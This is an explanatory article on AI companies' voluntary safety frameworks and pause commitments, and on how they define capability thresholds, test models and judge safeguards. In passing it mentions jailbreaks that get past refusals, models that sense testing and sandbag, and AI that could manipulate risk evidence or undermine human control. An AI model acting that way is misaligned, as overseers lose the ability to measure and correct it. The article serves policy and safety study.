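# Company commitments to hold back AI models when capabilities outpace safety measures

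## The promise to hold back, and where it comes from

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they test those models for severe risks and handle the risks they find. Many frameworks include a promise to delay, restrict or stop work on a model if its capabilities outpace the company's safety measures. Companies began making this promise voluntarily in 2023, and its wording and exceptions vary considerably between companies.

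Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was the first company to make this promise. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the matching safety procedures. Scaling meant any broad increase in a model's capability, whether from more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic's announcement of the policy mentioned having to "temporarily pause training", but the commitment in the policy omits the word "temporarily". A pause would last until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement on the British government's proposals, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's policy.

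The safety procedures come in numbered sets called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for a model that would substantially raise the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. By catastrophe the company meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level had one set of measures for training and storing a model, mostly security against theft, and another for using it, even by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic would therefore stop training if its security was too weak, and delay deployment if its protection against misuse was inadequate.

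To carry out this commitment, Anthropic would test for the next level's abilities every three months, and also after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly training compute adjusted for better methods. It aimed to make the tests trigger at a sixth of the effective compute that would raise real concern, so that a model whose effective compute grew fourfold between two tests would still be below that level by a factor of 1.5. If a test triggered and the next level's security measures were not ready, training would pause while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, staff would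 lock down the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior executives would meet to decide whether to delete them.

The sixfold margin proved hard to measure. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its techniques.

### The five parts of an if-then commitment

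Promises of this kind are called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky wrote a primer on them, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if necessary to do so. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, then called ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

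A complete commitment specifies five things: a capability threshold, the safeguards required at that threshold, what the company will do if a model reaches the threshold without those safeguards, who decides whether the threshold and safeguard requirements have been met, and any exceptions. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives a slightly different list (limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability) and covers exceptions in a separate passage.

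Help with biological weapons is the standard example. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to, but anyone can consult a widely available model, which might stand in for an expert adviser. Karnofsky's capability condition is met when a model could coach a malicious person to a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the person has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

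Nobody can test for that directly, since the experiment would involve making and releasing the weapon. Testers can instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a safer stand-in, but this is slow and expensive. More often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to manage the real task, but a model that passes may still be unable to do it. A cautious company would act once a model passes, without waiting for proof that it can do the real task.

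For a model past that point, Karnofsky requires two safeguards. Even determined users must reliably fail to get the advice from it, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. The second matters because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, which removes the first safeguard. Neither was easy to achieve in 2024, when users could still get around models' refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks.

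METR was more exact than Karnofsky about what a company must stop doing when a safeguard is missing. If it cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it must protect them as well as it can and not develop any more models with such abilities until its security is good enough. Karnofsky's rule on securing the weights is stricter. The company should not even store the model, which in practice probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

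Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic assessed itself. A staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure the company kept its commitments, and reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from the board. In the biological case, Anthropic would decide whether its model could coach a novice and whether its protections would hold, though it planned to consult outside biosecurity experts on the tests. Karnofsky thought the scheme would depend in the long run on qualified outside auditors and regulation.

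Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help in the defence, the company could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments. METR suggested a broader exception, under which a developer that found the risk from its rivals unacceptable, and had exhausted other ways of stopping them, might in some scenarios keep scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. A company racing a careless competitor to build a model that could help people make weapons might invoke METR's exception, but ordinary commercial carelessness would hardly have been enough to invoke Anthropic's.

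### Intentions and triggers

A company can lack all five parts and still sincerely intend to stop. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei, 2026). Taken literally, this goes further than the 2023 policy, because Anthropic would stop building AI altogether rather than hold back a model until its safeguards were ready. But the condition is that Anthropic's leaders change their minds. In that sentence Amodei names no ability that would change them, no test for it, and nobody outside the company who could declare that it was time to stop.

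Anthropic's promise to pause could be checked where its 2023 policy gave enough detail, but elsewhere it was closer to a statement of intent. One trigger for ASL-3 was a 50 percent success rate on a listed set of autonomous replication tasks. An outsider with access to the results could check whether a model had reached that figure and whether training had then stopped. The biological trigger was much vaguer. It was a "substantial" increase in risk, with tests still to come, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about the threat. The policy did not yet define ASL-4, though Anthropic promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

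Anthropic has since moved from a commitment towards a statement of intent. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated 14 May 2025, still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company withdrew its pause commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.1, dated 2 April 2026, clarifies that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it, but this freedom does not oblige the company to pause.

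### From one company to twelve

OpenAI followed Anthropic on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company planned to score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, both before and after applying safeguards. Under its own rule, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and could further develop only those that scored high or below. Anthropic's levels depended on what a model could do with its safety training stripped away, whereas OpenAI's rule depended on the risk that remained after safeguards, so a company confident in its safeguards could carry on with a very capable model.

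*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's version on 17 May 2024, a policy built on "Critical Capability Levels", its term for capability thresholds. If a model reached the test thresholds before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", as quoted in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper. More precise early-warning tests would count as an additional protocol, so Google DeepMind could respond to a warning by improving its tests instead of halting. The policy also left the safeguards for each threshold to be decided case by case.

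Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to develop or deploy a model further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below them. "In the extreme", they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risk below the thresholds. They agreed to publish frameworks covering all this by the next summit, in France.

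The Seoul text comes close to a promise to make an if-then commitment with unspecified terms. Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". The commitments were voluntary, and signatories could change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had compared twelve frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen signatories are not on that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

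Not all twelve frameworks contain the promise to hold back. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development, though all four had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, after METR's count, so the number of firm promises is probably lower now.

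### The case for a conditional promise

Most of the people who made the original case for these promises had also helped to design them. In 2023 some people thought that catastrophically dangerous AI might be close and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it too early to worry. METR argued that a conditional promise should suit both groups. The sceptics would have to do little beyond testing until a danger appeared, and the worried would get a halt if one did. For the most extreme abilities, such as a capacity to bring about human extinction, METR thought that the halt might have to be indefinite. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023, makes the same argument more combatively, claiming that campaigners for a general pause lacked a coherent policy and that these promises provided a concrete one.

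METR itself cautioned that the scheme halts development at the right moment only if the evaluations are accurate enough, and that the science behind them was very new. Karnofsky accepted that probably nobody would ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely. Postponing the sacrifice also has a drawback, because the company would have to hold back when it has a powerful new model and a great deal of money riding on it. Anthropic seems to have anticipated this, since it promised in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

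A second argument was that the promise would make safety work happen sooner. A company that cannot go past a certain point without strong security has a reason to start building it early, and Anthropic presented solving safety problems as the way to "unlock further scaling". There is some evidence for this. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other safety teams had to increase hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. That is the company's own account, though, and a growing company would have hired some of those people anyway.

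The best-supported hope today is that others would copy the idea. Anthropic spoke of a "race to the top", in which competition would push rivals to match good practice. Amodei describes one way this works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. METR saw voluntary policies as practice for regulation and never thought them sufficient. It edited its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to offer them as a substitute for law. Karnofsky more bluntly doubted that voluntary promises would hold companies back in the long run once they expected large profits.

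Lawmakers have since adopted parts of this format. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their capability thresholds. Signatories to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act are asked to define measurable risk tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks under both laws, credits METR's 2023 proposal as a source. The companies' leaders are now asking for more than these rules require. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei called for the government to block the development of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed much the same condition.

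## How frameworks define dangerous capability

An if-then commitment takes effect only when the company finds that a model has reached a capability threshold. A vague threshold gives the company a lot of freedom to decide that a model has not reached it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic does not.

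OpenAI last updated version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, adding a tier of Tracked Capability Levels below its Critical Capability Levels.

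| Domain | OpenAI, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High: gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat without human help. | Non-novel weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Novel weapons: replaces the scarce experts without whom a team could not develop new weapons of that kind. | Critical: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Tracked: helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm. Both also cover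 nuclear and radiological weapons. |
| Cyberattacks | High: removes bottlenecks to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal. | No threshold | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. No Tracked level. |
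| Automated AI research | High: has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates AI research, as indicated by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for several months. | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. | Critical (acceleration): use of AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Critical (automation): can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. |

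### Weapons and cyberattacks

The companies differ on how severe the harm must be. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic used similar figures to define a catastrophe in 2023, but it now uses the word in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it is uncertain whether Anthropic would call it catastrophic.

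A threshold for "help" also needs a baseline, because people can already get some help from other sources, such as a good library. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI, and Anthropic (for novel weapons) with the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline in the past keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. If a company compared each model only with last year's models, its models could go from harmless to very dangerous in small steps, none of which added enough help to cross the threshold.

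Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert backing, to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The May version requires only harm comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must enable a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes to design and use such a weapon without recruiting one of the world's top specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there are hundreds. The new threshold requires less harm but probably more capability, so it is hard to tell whether it is higher or lower overall.

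In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold mostly by letting attackers do much more of what they already do. It reaches the Critical threshold when it can do things that have little precedent, such as finding working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws defenders don't yet know about) of every severity in many critical systems. "Many" is vague, but testers can count exploits. Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by expected harm, so its staff have to estimate both what the model can do and what attackers would do with it.

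Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so a Claude model could become extremely good at hacking without crossing any threshold in the company's table. Anthropic does have a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, which covers AI that could plausibly carry out sabotage with grave and irreversible effects. To cross it, a model must also have extensive access to sensitive assets and be heavily relied on, so the same model might cross the threshold inside an AI company but not elsewhere.

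Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels are meant to identify less extreme risks sooner, according to an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The two levels so far are the lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Stealth and Situational Awareness. The latter covers a model that can work out relevant details of its own situation and get around basic oversight, so that without extra safeguards the company could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind assesses the remaining risk for a model at a Tracked level, but requires a full safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) only at a Critical level.

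Flynn and colleagues also describe a Critical level for harmful manipulation, which Google DeepMind added in September 2025 and still labels exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm.

### The pace of AI research

Automated AI research is harder to define as a dangerous capability, because much of the danger comes from how fast later models improve. OpenAI worries that new capabilities could arrive faster than its staff can find and reduce the risks. Google DeepMind expects the acceleration to come more from systems of models built into research workflows than from any single model. This makes a promise of the form "if a model can do X" hard to apply, since the company may find that its research as a whole has sped up without being able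 to identify which model to hold back.

OpenAI and Anthropic include numbers in their definitions. OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical capability is a generational improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Its example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. The difference is large. In an example, Anthropic assumes that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Fitting two such years into one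 would require a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

The table below compares the two companies' examples. It assumes that both measure from the same normal pace, though they may not.

| Pace compared with normal | Time for OpenAI's example generation | Yearly gain in Anthropic's example | Meets Anthropic's figure of two? | Meets OpenAI's figure of five? |
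|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 20 weeks | 9 times | No | No |
| 2 times | 10 weeks | 81 times | Yes | No |
| 3 times | just under 7 weeks | 729 times | Yes | No |
| 5 times | 4 weeks | 59,049 times | Yes | Yes |

A threefold speed-up would therefore be well above Anthropic's figure and well below OpenAI's. A company that waited for OpenAI's fivefold pace would develop many more generations of models before its lagging indicator was met, and "several months" at that pace would add several more.

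OpenAI can also classify a model as Critical based on a leading indicator, a superhuman research-scientist agent. Either indicator is enough, so such an agent would be Critical even if progress had sped up only threefold, or not yet at all. The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but it is much more open to argument, because what counts as superhuman research is harder to settle than a release date.

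Anthropic's alternative is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. This factor compares costs, unlike OpenAI's fivefold speed-up. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number specified.

By version 3.4 Anthropic had dropped the 2018–2024 baseline. The pace of progress must now be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic added in July that it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would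 be dramatically slower without AI. The threshold could therefore remain uncrossed while AI did most of the research, if some other obstacle offset its gains. Anthropic explains that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The difference between Anthropic's twofold figure and OpenAI's fivefold one began to matter in practice in November 2026. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement), reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the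 acceleration. The range runs from well below Anthropic's figure to well above it, but all of it is below the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator. On the same evidence, one company could be at its most serious research threshold while the other could regard its own as some way off.

On 10 November Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing for the company's stock market listing, in which Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. There is a good reason for this, since research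 that has already sped up takes time to appear in finished models. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check, and as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them.

### From a test to a finding

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it can run cheaply on many models. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. If a model gets such a score, OpenAI can follow up with slower and more expensive studies, such as having experts test whether the model gives dangerous help. Staff write up the results in a capabilities report, and the company then judges all the evidence together.

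OpenAI would not rate a new model High in biology solely because it reached the preset score on questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. Biologists might then work with the model and find that its advice breaks down over a project of several weeks, and OpenAI could place it below the threshold despite the score. The biologists might equally find that the model guides beginners better than its score suggested.

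Google DeepMind follows a similar process, but first decides whether a model needs a full assessment. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it, though it may skip this for low-risk releases such as access for a few trusted testers. For a later version, it checks whether the model has gained much in general ability, and repeats the assessment only if the gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk. The main tests are "early warning evaluations". If the results reach an "alert threshold", staff work out with internal and external experts how close the model is to the Critical level, and draw up a response plan.

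Anthropic started with the most fixed procedure and has moved furthest from it. Its 2023 policy listed certain tests and pass marks, including the autonomous replication tasks. In October 2024 it decided that those replication abilities did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, arguing that such tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It now says it cannot give much detail in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. These reasons are fair, but outsiders can check much less without published pass marks.

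All these procedures rely on test results that give only a lower bound on a model's capability. Success shows that the model can do a task, provided it had not already seen the answer, but failure shows only that it could not do the task with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. Someone else may get better results. For example, a model that solves a problem on 20 percent of attempts will probably fail if tested once, but it has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise the right answer can keep asking until the model produces it.

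Testing a model on an easier version of a dangerous task is useful because a model that fails it should also fail the real task. That inference holds only if the testers have tried roughly as hard as an attacker would to draw out the model's abilities. Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into this than its own testers, and therefore wants its evaluations to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, because it does not expect anyone else to try much harder than Google to speed that up, so it may also use its own rate of progress as evidence. The assumption about effort is reasonable, but measuring progress gives a late warning, because the speed-up has to happen before anyone can measure it.

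### Acting on proof or on doubt

Because test results are lower bounds on a model's capability, it matters a great deal how a company treats inconclusive ones. It can act once it has shown that a model crossed a threshold, or once it can no longer rule that out. If the company's experts put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 30 percent, the first rule lets the company proceed, while the second requires it to have the stronger safeguards already in place or hold the model back.

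Anthropic adopted a version of the second rule in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. OpenAI used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness level when the company cannot rule out a loss of control. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is closer to requiring proof, since it takes effect if Anthropic "determines" that the conditions hold. But the conditions require less certainty, because Anthropic may rely on an expected doubling and the link to automation need only be plausible.

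The argument for acting on doubt is that adding safeguards too late is worse than adding them too early. A company that adds them too early loses time and money, but one that adds them too late may have already released something it cannot take back. Because tests tend to understate ability, a company that waits for proof will also be late more often than early. But nobody can completely rule out a dangerous ability, so a company that took the rule literally would have to stop at once. The rule therefore needs a limit on how much doubt is tolerable. A company that triggers its strongest measures on every remote possibility will also find it harder to persuade its staff and customers the next time.

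Anthropic's models of July 2026 show how much this choice can matter. According to Zinner, Anthropic's public risk report said the models had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not. A rule that requires proof would therefore have counted the threshold as uncrossed in July, while a rule that acts on doubt would have required Anthropic to treat it as crossed. The gap between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such measurements, so the choice of rule mattered far more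 than the exact figure.

Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment or see the unredacted version. Four days later, Anthropic announced its own finding, which it based on expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones.

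### Buffers and testing intervals

A model can become more capable between tests, through further training or better tools and prompts, and a test can miss capabilities the model already has. A safety buffer, the gap between the capability level at which a company acts and the level that would be dangerous, has to be large enough to cover both.

Anthropic's first policy set a buffer of a factor of six in effective compute and required tests at every fourfold increase and every three months. In October 2024 the company dropped the buffer and instead asked its testers for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It kept the fourfold increase as a trigger for tests, but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements made after training.

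Anthropic gave practical reasons for these changes. Its latest round of tests had run three days late because staff wanted to improve how they elicited the model's capabilities, and the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test frequently at times when they might have spent the effort on better tests. It had also found the sixfold margin hard to measure, and an inaccurate figure can be worse than none. But uncertainty about the size of a buffer is ordinarily a reason to make it larger, and once Anthropic removed the number, nobody outside the company could tell how much room for error it was allowing.

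Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. These extra triggers matter because a fixed interval covers more progress as research speeds up. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, effective compute grows threefold in six months. At double the pace, it would grow ninefold in six months, exceeding the old sixfold buffer.

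Google DeepMind designs its alert thresholds to give warning if a model might reach a Critical level before the next full assessment, rather than setting a fixed interval in months. It may test more often or change the thresholds if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also update a threshold after a model sets off an alert, if staff judge that the model is still far from the Critical level and that the risk is acceptable. This is sensible when the original threshold was too low, but it means the company can change the threshold after a model has reached it.

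### Where measurement breaks down

Tests are most useful for ruling out danger while models still fail them. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, the test is saturated and can't distinguish a model that is just good enough to pass from a much more capable one. A company that has to show its models are safely below a threshold then loses its easiest evidence. The company can write harder tests, but these take longer to build and run, and the next model may saturate them too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

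On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold in its policy at the time for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it added that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic still published a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5. The policy would have required something similar if the model had crossed the threshold, so on this point Anthropic acted on its doubts without formally finding that the model had crossed it.

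Two weeks later Anthropic replaced AI R&D-4 with the threshold based on the pace of progress, but the new threshold did not make the judgement easier. In its February risk report, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low catastrophic risk from automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By November the difficulty was partly in interpreting the evidence. METR saw a great deal of internal data and found that much of the evidence Anthropic had kept confidential had more than one plausible reading.

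Weak elicitation is a more ordinary failure, and companies can do more about it. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, in which testers take the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. Still, these techniques were well known and took little effort to use, and Anthropic had put more thought into its testing policy than most companies. Its first policy had called for spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation. It replaced this figure with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries, which is a better standard in principle but harder to verify.

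More recently, testers have worried about models that suspect they are being tested. Such a model might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for guarding against sabotage by misaligned models, but does not guarantee it, because AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

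The meaning of a low score depends on the assumption that a model treats a test like any other task. That assumption is weaker when the model suspects it is being tested, although it may still try its hardest.

OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could do if it were trying. The upper limit is safer when testers cannot tell whether they have overcome the problem, but it makes the company rely much less on measurement and more on judgement. Automated research makes this worse. Anthropic warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, its readers should consider that the systems may have manipulated key evidence.

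## What counts as adequate safeguards, and what stops without them

Once a company finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough for work to continue. Anthropic used to judge this mainly by a list of required controls, but since February 2026 it has preferred a strong argument that the model will not lead to catastrophe. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. These standards require different evidence, and a company under pressure can interpret each one loosely in a different way.

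### A list of controls

In version 3.0 of its policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic summarised the protections that make up ASL-3, which it first applied to a model in 2025. They include classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, with exemptions only for trusted users. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, has its own testers attack them, and gathers intelligence on real threats. Security controls protect the model's weights.

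A list of required controls is the easiest standard for an outsider to check. An auditor with access to the company could confirm that each control is in place without judging how likely a biological attack is. Staff can also use the list to see what to build long before they need it.

But a company can have every item on the list and still be unsafe. For example, a scheme that pays $500 for a way past the filters counts as a bug bounty, but few skilled people would spend a month on it. Lists also go out of date. Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first set, Constitutional Classifiers, but attackers will have had years to practise against filters of that kind. The company says it will keep its protections at least as strong and expects them to remain adequate. It doesn't guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

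It is harder to list the required safeguards for abilities that no model has yet. If the list is too strict, the company may have to pause because it lacks a control that turns out to be unnecessary, and if it is too lax, the company can comply fully while the risk stays high. Anthropic started to move away from lists in October 2024, when it took ideas from safety cases for judging whether its safeguards were adequate. It later concluded that lists for future levels were "overly rigid", and now uses ASLs only to describe the protections on existing models.

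### OpenAI's outcome test

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. Staff first identify how the planned deployment could lead to such harm. For each path to harm, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and the performance it must reach. They record this in a Safeguards Report, with an estimate of the residual risk and any notable limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient.

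If a model could help a novice make a known pathogen, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses such requests even when users try to jailbreak it, or that if someone got through, monitors would catch them before they did unacceptable harm. OpenAI might also give access only to people it trusts. It would need a separate argument for the danger that the model itself misbehaves. It could argue that the model can't do the harm alone, reliably follows instructions, or has no access to anything it could do damage with.

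Under this test, a company gets no credit for a control that doesn't work, and it can replace safeguards as attackers change their methods. But the word "sufficiently" is vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that sufficiently minimizing the risk "sounds necessary and sufficient for any dangerous capability level". That is right, so the phrase alone doesn't establish whether OpenAI would accept, for example, a yearly chance of one in 1,000 of an attack that kills 5,000 people (five expected deaths a year), only a chance of one in 100,000 (0.05 expected deaths a year), or neither. The performance levels for individual safeguards make the test more exact, but OpenAI chooses them for each deployment, so outsiders can't know them in advance.

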